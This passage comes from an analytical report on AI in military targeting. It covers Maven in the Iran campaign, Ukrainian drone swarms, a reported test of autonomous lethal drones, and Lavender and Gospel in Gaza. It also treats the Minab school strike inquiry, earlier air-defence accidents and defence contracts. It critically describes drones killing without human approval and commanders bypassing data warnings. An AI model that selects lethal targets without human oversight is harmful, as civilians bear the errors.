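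According to CENTCOM's list, summarised by Defense One (2026), the first targets included headquarters, missile sites and ships. A headquarters building does not move, so planners can choose a weapon for it long before a war. Once the first strikes had damaged the air defences, American aircraft could return with little risk. Just Security describes this as air supremacy, a stronger condition than the local air superiority Caine claimed on the third day.

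The daily figures also suggest that the speed of targeting software did not set the pace of strikes. If it had, strikes should have held steady or increased as more people used the software. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that peak daily use of language models in MSS rose by 4,425 per cent, to about 45 times the earlier level. Yet the number of targets struck per day fell by about two-thirds after the first day and never returned to its initial level. A force working through a prepared list of targets would produce this pattern, but so would tired crews or a shortage of easy targets.

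The supply of aircraft also limits how many targets can be struck. A staff that could approve twice as many targets would still need aircraft or missiles to hit them. By 28 March CENTCOM had counted more than 11,000 combat flights, about one for each target struck, though this ratio is crude because one bomber can hit several targets and ships also fire missiles.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 700 of the first 1,000 targets were already on a list, and that software made it ten times faster to find and prepare the other 300. Without the software, the force would have hit the 700 listed targets and only 30 others that day. The software would have raised the day's total from 730 to 1,000, an increase of 37 per cent. CSIS's claim of a tenfold increase in targets struck would be wrong, even though the software made part of the work ten times faster.

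This calculation could understate Maven's role, because planners may have used MSS to build the list. Palantir names AI-enabled planning among the platform's basic functions. The software may also have mattered more later in the campaign, when crews had to look for launchers that moved. Klare describes a system that can read damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. To measure Maven's contribution, an outsider would need to know how many targets came from earlier plans, how many the staff found during the war and how long each type took. The Pentagon has not published these figures and declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the software produced in Iran.

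The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. He said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This is one commander's estimate, but it is more precise than the other claims about speed because he specified the task. Faster intelligence also has a benefit that target counts don't measure, since a crew that learns of a missile battery in time can avoid it.

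### Approval and results in Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper has given an assurance that people make every final decision to shoot. No public evidence contradicts him, but none shows how long those people took or how many proposals they refused. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time for reviewing each target was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House, who feared that approval could become a formality but did not report that it had.

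*The Hour That Worked*, Oktenli's guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, compares the 2026 campaign with the American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which involved seven B-2 bombers. Planners had matched each weapon to its target long before that raid, so people exercised their judgement while they had time. Oktenli argues that in 2026, targeting at machine speed removed the interval in which someone would have checked old data.

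The contrast is too simple, because by Caine's account the opening attack of 2026 also relied on months or years of planning. An early decision protects people only if someone checks the facts again before the strike, and apparently nobody did so for the Minab school. This objection does not affect Oktenli's practical proposal that every targeting process, fast or slow, should include a point at which a named person confirms that the data are current, and that allies should be able to inspect it.

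The results of the campaign are in dispute. Cooper testified to Congress that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. Medill News Service notes that he was contradicting reports of intelligence assessments that Iran had kept most of its prewar missile capacity. O'Connor cites Axios reporting that by July Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

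It would be unfair to blame the software for this, since former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as designed. Feldstein criticizes the people in charge, who in his view "conflated speed/scale with military victory". An empty list still suggests a limit to what faster targeting can achieve. Software can speed up the search only for things that sensors can detect, and the missiles that matter most may be the ones Iran has hidden well.

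Independent work on harm to civilians is scarce. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, studied Maven's early use in Somalia. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm, and reports that harm rose after its introduction. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. But the finding counts against the assumption that better detection automatically makes strikes safer. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm and therefore don't get them.

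### Swarms over Ukrainian trenches

Publicly reported Ukrainian swarms are far smaller. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a night attack by three drones using software from Swarmer, the company whose peer network lets drones divide up their work (summarised in Cherevko, 2025, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*). One drone scouted and planned a route, and the other two decided when to drop their bombs on a Russian position. The attackers in such missions are large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench.

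A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight at once, and tests had involved 25. The first use in the field, about a year earlier, was to lay mines, which did not require the drones to recognise an enemy. Swarmer was preparing a test with 100 drones. Its chief executive has given 690 as the maximum, which looks like a technical ceiling, since Kryzhanivska reports that 690 units could connect to the system at the same time.

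The software cut the crew for a three-drone mission from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. This is a substantial saving for an army short of soldiers, but it applies only to the people who direct the flight, and the drones still need the same number of bombs. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, by Robert Tollast, points out that drone operators also depend on drivers, engineers, communications specialists and people who assemble the bombs.

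At one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. Cherevko does not say how many drones were flying or how Swarmer fixed the problem. When every drone messages every other, the number of messages grows so quickly as drones are added that a design that works with three drones can fail in a test with 25. However, the short distances between the drones make their links harder for an enemy to jam.

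Swarmer claims 100,000 combat missions. Swarms could have flown all of them only if a thousand units had each matched the Ukrainian officer's record. The figure more likely covers every flight that used any part of the company's software, including flights by single drones. If so, it is evidence that soldiers find the software useful, but not that swarms are common.

Ukrainian officials are more cautious than the company. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, said in 2026 that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase", according to *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, an AFP report in Kyiv Post. Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said projects existed but were not large, and that mass deployment was possible in the coming years. Tollast also writes that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine, and prefers to speak of one operator controlling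 several machines.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a swarm. Three drones that settle the order of an attack among themselves are a small swarm in the ordinary sense, but many people imagine hundreds of robots. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in 2025, involved 117 partly autonomous drones, but Tollast calls it only "swarm-like". Units may also use a product in combat while the ministry is still testing it, so Tsvok and the officer could both be right.

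The accounts differ more seriously on who chooses the target. In Cherevko's summary, the operator sets a search area, the scout drone identifies a target, and the operator then orders the attack. Alex Fink, who runs Swarmer's American business, told AFP that either the drones fly to an area by themselves and human pilots then attack, or operators pick the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. He said that nobody could yet trust the technology to decide what was a valid target.

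These descriptions can be consistent with each other if a person looks at what the scout has found before giving the order, but they are not consistent with the kill-box missions that Swarmer's chief executive has described. The company may sell software that can work in all these ways and let each unit choose among them. A mission log would show which ones crews use, but the public evidence consists of interviews.

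### Armed ground robots and drones together

Ground robots can carry heavier weapons than small drones and stay in one place for longer, but they sit close to the ground, so their operators see little. Ukrainian units therefore use flying drones to find the way and watch for the enemy. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only machines. Its spokesman described dozens of ground robots and drones working together, some watching, some laying or clearing mines and others firing machine guns. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported the attack but relied on the brigade's account.

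Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade made a similar claim in July 2025 and published video. The brigade said that flying drones and ground robots loaded with explosives hit a Russian position, that the surviving soldiers surrendered when another robot approached, and that a drone then guided them towards Ukrainian lines. Video is better evidence than a statement because analysts can sometimes confirm the location by comparing the landscape with satellite images. But it can't show how many earlier attempts failed, and units seldom publish their failures.

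In both cases, people controlled the machines remotely and coordinated them by talking to each other. The robots replaced soldiers at the most dangerous point, which is valuable in itself, but the attacks do not show that robots can plan an assault together. Ukraine uses many of its ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded.

Russia also sent small tracked robots with grenade launchers towards Ukrainian positions near Berdychi, west of Avdiivka, in the spring of 2024. Ukrainian footage showed drones destroying some of them. This confirms that Russia used armed robots in combat and that a slow vehicle in open ground is an easy target for a drone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, quoted by AFP, made a stronger claim in April 2026, writing that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The word "likely" matters because an outsider who examines a wreck may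 find a computer that could select targets but not learn whether it did so on that flight.

### The report of killing without oversight

*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by Gerald Mako in Small Wars Journal, recounts a June 2026 report that Ukraine had tested such a weapon on Russian soldiers. In mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed soldiers without anyone approving the individual attacks. The developers are said to have called this setting "Terminator mode".

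The claim comes from one named person, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He may well know what happened, but a developer can also gain from a reputation for advanced technology. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Mako writes that it is unlikely to, because Ukraine officially says it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement.

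The technical part of the story is plausible, since drones that continue towards a target after jamming cuts the pilot's link are already common in Ukraine. But a person has usually chosen the target before those drones fly the last stretch alone. At Chasiv Yar, the software would have had to find people and classify them as enemies. This would be safer in an area where the only people were soldiers, but the report does not establish that there were no civilians in the area or that every soldier was Russian.

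Mako says that the case, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, but a United Nations panel may have described an earlier case. The panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any drone had killed someone in that mode. As Mako notes, drones that cut their links leave few operator logs or video recordings, so reports of such attacks are hard to verify or disprove. Software recovered from a drone would help only if it came with a record of the flight.

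### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's systems in Gaza worked mainly with intelligence data. *Gospel* recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while *Lavender* marks people as suspected members of armed groups. In November 2023, the Israeli military described Gospel as a tool that quickly produces recommendations for an analyst to check. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said earlier that year that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. Forces attacked half of those, he said. His figures count targets listed, so they measure the software's own work more closely than a count of targets struck in Iran does.

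Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that the system rated the residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 people. They said the army accepted its results after checking a sample and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, *Where's Daddy?*, alerted them when a marked person had gone home.

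If those numbers are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the whole list would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 working days. The check would also have caught almost none of the most likely mistakes. Officers told Abraham that the system sometimes marked police, rescue workers or people who shared a name with a militant. Most of these people were also men, so confirming a man's voice or name could not expose the error.

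The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture, which the Guardian found after Abraham's article appeared. In the lecture, an officer who led AI work in Israel's signals-intelligence unit explained how machine learning had helped find new members of armed groups during the fighting in 2021.

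Outsiders can be fairly confident that both systems exist and that Israel has used machine learning to look for individual militants. Brennan, writing in November 2026, treats Israel's use of both as settled. Claims about the error rate, the 20-second review and the number of listed people whom Israel attacked still rest on unnamed officers. Testimony from six people with direct knowledge is better evidence than testimony from one developer, particularly since several of the six described their own conduct. But the Guardian's first report on Lavender relied on the same interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. Human Rights Watch criticised the systems in September 2024 and warned that they could lead to unlawful strikes, but it relied largely on published statements and press reports.

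The officers also told Abraham that commanders had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant. The military disputed this as well. If it is true, people set that limit, and a more accurate Lavender would not have changed it. Any account of Gaza has to consider the system's accuracy separately from the number of civilian deaths commanders allowed, because a strike on a correctly identified militant in a crowded home can kill more people than a strike on a wrongly identified man alone on a road.

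### How the cases compare

| Case | Functions joined | Who approved strikes | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSS in Iran | Data feeds, detection, ranking, strike planning and damage review | Officers, according to CENTCOM | Good for the number of targets, weak for Maven's share of the work |
| Swarmer in Ukraine | Search, route planning and division of an attack | An operator or pilot, according to the company | Fair for small groups, weak for large swarms |
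| Ground robots in Ukraine | Remote-controlled robots and drones, coordinated by people | Remote operators | Fair for single attacks, with some video |
| Reported test at Chasiv Yar | Search, target selection and attack | Nobody, once the drones had cut their links | Very weak, with one named source |
| Lavender and Gospel in Gaza | Intelligence data, marking of targets and tracking of people | Intelligence officers and commanders | Good for the systems' existence, fair for how officers used them |

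Approval of strikes is best documented in Gaza, because officers who had reviewed targets described the process to a reporter. Nobody has published a comparable account from the staff who approved strikes in Iran. American officials have released figures for speed, users and targets, but these don't show how long officers spent reviewing each target. The average review time and the share of proposals rejected would be far more informative, and a military could publish both without naming any targets.

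## Accident investigations

The Pentagon's inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, examined databases, satellite images, targeting records and computer logs, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper that summarised a Bloomberg investigation. Investigators can use such records to find where an error entered the chain and who had a chance to stop it. But the Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab, so much of the account relies on unnamed officials. Findings are public for several older cases in which American air-defence crews mistook civilian or friendly aircraft for attackers.

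### What is documented about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during lessons. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries Bloomberg's investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites two other counts, 168 children and 14 teachers according to Iranian state media, and 156 people, including 120 children, according to Amnesty International.

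Fairly strong evidence indicates that the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile. Just Security describes a video of a Tomahawk hitting the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door that day, and photographs of fragments that experts found consistent with a Tomahawk. The New York Times (2026) pointed out that no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. Just Security reports three impacts, the second on a prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved the pupils, while the Los Angeles Times reports two missiles.

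Satellite images show that the building stood inside the base in 2013. By 2016 it had a fence and its own entrance, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In December 2025 dozens of people were apparently playing in the yard, according to Sofokleous10's *Με δεδομένα που δεν είχαν ενημερωθεί πάνω από 10 χρόνια* (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's reporting.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, publicly confirmed to senators in May that his command's team for civilian casualties had shrunk from ten officers to one within a year, according to *Úder na školu v Íránu byl jediný incident s civilními oběťmi*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz. He also told Congress that the school stood on an active missile base, according to *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.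 That claim is hard to reconcile with the school's fence and separate entrance, although the Guards did use buildings on the same block.

### What officials have told reporters

Anonymous officials, some directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, have described how the school became a target. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the authoritative target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. They reportedly used an image about seven years old that did not show the school. The pitch was already visible in 2018, so either the image was older than reported or nobody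 recognised what was in it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed the record to Central Command with a code labelling the building a military target, and officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), people familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school building itself was on the target list. So the missiles apparently did not stray from a target next door.

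When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer images. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN, reports that analysts did not manage to update every record before the war and began with mobile and more threatening sites. Starting with launchers makes sense because they move, but a building's use can also change, and buildings are the easiest targets to photograph again.

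The software for developing targets contained warnings that some records were out of date. According to Sofokleous10, a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could go on the strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed such warnings, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's questions about this (*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

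Staff then entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing such lists from hours to minutes. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. Palantir could therefore be right about its obligations even if the staff were relying on a check that nobody performed.

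Two further reviews might have caught the mistake, but neither was compulsory. One is *target vetting*, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called skipping it on the first day of a campaign unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it for this strike. The other is a review by specialists in civilian harm, which had become routine. Officials said none took place for the Minab strike, partly because of the staff cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve the team. They could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

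### How far the accounts agree

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which looked like a common human mistake. By September, with six more months of evidence, officials involved in the inquiry were blaming excessive reliance on AI, among other things. Nobody outside the inquiry can check their summary of that evidence. Both accounts could be true. People failed to update the record, and others may then have missed the mistake because they trusted the software to catch it. This would be an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the experiments with aircraft pictures could not measure.

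CNN reported that commanders had a warning and went ahead, while Bloomberg reported that staff waited for a warning that never came. One possible explanation for the difference is that the warning appeared in the target-development software but did not transfer to Maven with the record, so people who saw the target later had no sign of a problem. No published account confirms this. If so, showing the date of the last check next to each target would have been an easy remedy. But if the officers read the warning and overrode it, a second warning would probably have made little difference.

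The warning may also have been too common to attract attention. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, according to Aydogan. If most records carried the same alert, commanders could not have used it to pick out the school and would have had to order a new check of most of the list. That was probably feasible, because planners had worked on the campaign for months and, if each check took ten minutes, 20 people could have covered 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit preplanned targets in a war of choice is different from responding to an attack.

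More automation could have helped with the database. Some targeting experts propose an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would send anything odd to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Palantir had said this kind of check was not its responsibility. There are no public figures on how many errors the function misses, and staff now have more reason to leave the checking to Maven. The function would not stop a commander who was willing to bypass a warning. Preventing that would take a rule that nobody on the spot can waive, such as a ban on striking a fixed site without a recent image. Commanders would accept the delay only if they valued the check more than being able to strike extra targets.

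### The delayed report and the UN finding

The military also made little use of what it learned after the strike. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes a three-stage damage assessment. The first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. The third, a broad review that DIA analysts almost always carry out after a noteworthy strike, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources also said that only a handful of officers could see what the service members involved had told investigators, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have learned from those accounts.

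A US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that it had been delayed since April because the failures went back years and needed more examination. This is a reasonable explanation for taking time to decide who was to blame, but Central Command could have warned its officers about outdated records without deciding that first.

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war, and called for the findings to be published.

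The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A senior official told Bloomberg that the country "does not target civilians", which does not address the finding about a failure to check. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterms at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand it over. On 22 November, the Russian outlet 72news.ru's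 *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) reported that the causes of the strike had still not been stated.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off. All 290 people on board died.

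The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reviewed recordings from Aegis, the system that joins the cruiser's radar, displays and missiles. These showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members had reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. Fogarty's report concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the system's data.

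A data link may have added to the confusion. Vincennes had first labelled the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had labelled it 4131. The link matched both tracks to the same aircraft and kept the number 4131. The number 4474 then went to an American military jet far away. Later analysts have suggested that the captain of Vincennes asked about 4474 and received the figures for the military jet, which was descending. If so, the software merged the two tracks correctly, but some of the people using it were still using the old number. This would not explain the military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

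The captain had less than four minutes to decide. The large screen in front of him showed the aircraft as a symbol without its altitude. The altitude was on a smaller display, where a sailor had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. An arrow that automatically showed climb or descent would have been easy to program and might have prevented the disaster. Automatic firing would have been a much riskier change, because its rules would have had to cover an unidentified aircraft that flew towards a warship and did not answer radio calls. The captain of Sides, who also followed the airliner on radar, judged that it was not a threat. He was not in a gun battle, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but his judgment shows that the available data could support the right conclusion.

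### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew members died. In April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between these two accidents, the pilot of an American F-16 took a Patriot radar for a threat and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

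A British board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile because its flight matched the general criteria for one. The board thought these criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery sent an electronic identification request and received no friendly reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery was also working without some of its communications equipment, which had not yet arrived. The battery's crew saw a missile symbol coming towards them and had about a minute to react.

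The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's overall performance and published a summary in 2005. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles, but found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that batteries had too little contact with the wider air-defence network, and that crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With some 60 batteries in the field, friendly aircraft could pass in front of a Patriot radar millions of times, so even a very low misclassification rate was likely to kill someone, another example of the base-rate problem.

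The board recommended giving operators more control. More control would help only if operators also had better information, because a person did decide to fire at the Tornado and had little reason to doubt the symbol on the screen. Slower, more manual operation would make it harder to stop ballistic missiles, a task Patriot had performed well. A good compromise might be to automate less when the target could be an aircraft, and to keep faster procedures when its speed and path clearly rule that out.

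### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. After a period of real attacks, the cruiser shot down one of the carrier's own F/A-18s and fired at a second, which escaped. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived.

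The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the captain had a poor understanding of the situation and was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him. Other contributing factors were problems with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and sharing tracks, too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group, and a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully enough.

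The radar tracked a real object and the missile hit it, but the crew had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile. A reliable automatic exchange of identities would probably have helped, since the carrier was well placed to know where its own jets were. Without that identification, automatic firing would have made the same mistake sooner. The crew might also have prevented the shot without new technology if its members had been as ready to speak up as the junior sailors who can stop a landing on a carrier's deck.

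### The failed connections compared

The table uses the Tornado for the Patriot cases, because its causes are the clearest.

| Case | What worked as designed | Connection that failed | What the person saw | Automation that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Missile guidance | From the analyst's note to the target database | A site labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility | A comparison with recent images and public maps |
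| Vincennes | Radar and the merging of tracks | From the new track number to people using the old one, according to later analysts | A symbol without an altitude | An arrow for climb or descent |
| Patriot | Classification under the written criteria | From the aircraft and the wider network to the battery | A symbol for an incoming missile | A dependable feed of friendly positions |
| Gettysburg | Radar tracking and the missile | From the carrier group to the cruiser | An apparent missile attack | A dependable exchange of identities |

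In each case, people outside the firing unit had information that contradicted what the unit believed about its target. An analyst had noticed the changes at Minab, the captain of Sides had judged the airliner harmless, and the forces operating the two military jets knew they were flying. The networks had collected the right information but either did not get it to the person deciding whether to fire or did not make it stand out when it arrived.

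Automation that carries such information between units would therefore have helped in all four cases, but automation that fires based on an existing label would not have helped in any. Designers can add the first kind without the second, though they often advertise both as ways to increase speed. Even the first kind needs care, because an automatic correction of the track number may have confused the crew of the Vincennes.

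The cases differ in how much time people had. The crews of the ships and the Patriot battery had minutes at most and believed they were under attack. At Minab, the building endangered nobody, the note was almost seven years old, and the site could not move. Someone had to correct a record, and the organisation had years to do it. Better software for split-second decisions would do little about that kind of failure.

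### Failures that nobody investigates

Cooper told the Senate in May that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, according to *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school* (Hernandez, 2026). As an error rate, that would be less than one in 10,000. But The New York Times had verified damage to 22 schools during the war, and Cooper said the Pentagon had not investigated those cases. Some of the damage may have come from Israeli strikes or from attacks on real targets nearby. If even nine of the other schools were hit because of American targeting errors, the rate would be ten times as high. Airwars has recorded at least 300 civilian deaths in the war, and its director, Emily Tripp, called the idea of investigating only Minab ridiculous, according to iDNES.cz.

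Investigators tend to examine accidents that outsiders can see. At Minab, many children died, video showed a Tomahawk, and commercial satellite images were available. A mistaken strike on a lone truck in the desert would probably leave no such evidence, and the staff might record it as a success.

Strikes that go well receive even less attention, so nobody can tell how unusual the conditions at Minab were. If commanders overrode an out-of-date warning for 500 targets and one turned out to be a school, the disaster rate would be 0.2 per cent. If they overrode it for only ten, the rate would be 10 per cent. Both rates might be unacceptable, but they would call for different remedies. Officials have not said how many warnings the commanders overrode.

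Hindsight can mislead investigators. After an accident, they search for missed warnings and usually find some, as they did with the 97 emails at Knight Capital, but the same warnings may have preceded hundreds of strikes that hit the right target. To find out, the Pentagon could choose 100 strikes at random and investigate each as thoroughly as the Minab strike. If old images, skipped reviews and hurried approvals were just as common in the strikes that went well, they would be poor predictors of error, although they might still be worth fixing. Even if the sample contained no wrong targets, the same rule of three that applies to exercises means the true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, or almost 400 mistakes in a campaign with 13,000 targets.

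## Contracts, budgets and disputes: effects on companies and states

The argument over Minab was partly about what Palantir's contracts made it responsible for. Contracts are also some of the best public evidence of who gains influence when separate functions are combined into one system.

### What the Maven figures mean

In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) gives the value as $480 million and reports that a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling, the most the government may order under it, to $1.3 billion. Actual orders can be much lower.

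| Date | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million | Value of Palantir's five-year Maven contract |
| May 2025 | $1.3 billion | New ceiling for Maven, through 2029 |
| July 2025 | $10 billion | Army framework agreement that combined 75 Palantir contracts |
| Fiscal year 2027 | $2.3 billion | Request to Congress for MSS and the Joint Fires Network together |

None of these amounts is what Palantir has received for Maven. Adding them up could also count some money twice, because orders under the Army framework and the Maven ceiling may overlap. The headline in Tom's Hardware puts investment in the platform at $13 billion, but the article contains no such figure for Maven. The closest number is the $13.4 billion in the Pentagon's 2026 budget for AI and autonomy as a whole, of which $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft.

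The scope of the Maven contract is unclear. CSIS says MSS work was added in autumn 2025, but Albon reported that the 2024 contract was for expanding MSS.

The 2027 request is larger than the whole Maven ceiling through 2029. Either the ceiling will have to rise again, or much of the money is for other companies, government staff and the Joint Fires Network, a related platform for managing battles. CSIS does not say how the money is divided, and Congress can change the amount.

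In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that MSS become a *programme of record*, which has its own line in the Pentagon's long-term budget plan. Officials expected to complete the change by 30 September. The change may matter more than any of the sums above, because a programme of record continues until somebody cancels it, without the renewals an experiment needs.

### Anduril's contracts and the spread of Maven

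On 5 October 2026, Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. The system costs more than $1 billion for one division, so larger orders will probably follow. Palantir's software is part of its data layer.

The two companies swap roles in TITAN, an Army ground station that collects targeting data from many sensors. Smith (2026) reports in *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* that Palantir, a software company, leads production and Anduril handles the hardware. This reverses the traditional arrangement, in which companies that build vehicles or aircraft lead such projects and hire others to write the software.

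MSS has also spread through the services. Since 1 October 2026, every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to get accounts. Before then, only selected commands had access, and only on the secret network. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines used MSS in one summer month, and that the Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. If the Marines gave up MSS, they would also need a new way to file routine reports. The Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, names MSS in its November force plan, according to Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. The plan states an intention, and the service had yet to announce a contract.

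Palantir is also gaining related work. Military Times' *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026) describes software that will replace nine older systems and track ammunition from production to use. The Army chose Palantir over competitors after a six-week selection. If the Army later linked this software to its targeting tools, a ranking program could factor in which missiles were in stock, and Palantir would supply both the ammunition software and the targeting tools.

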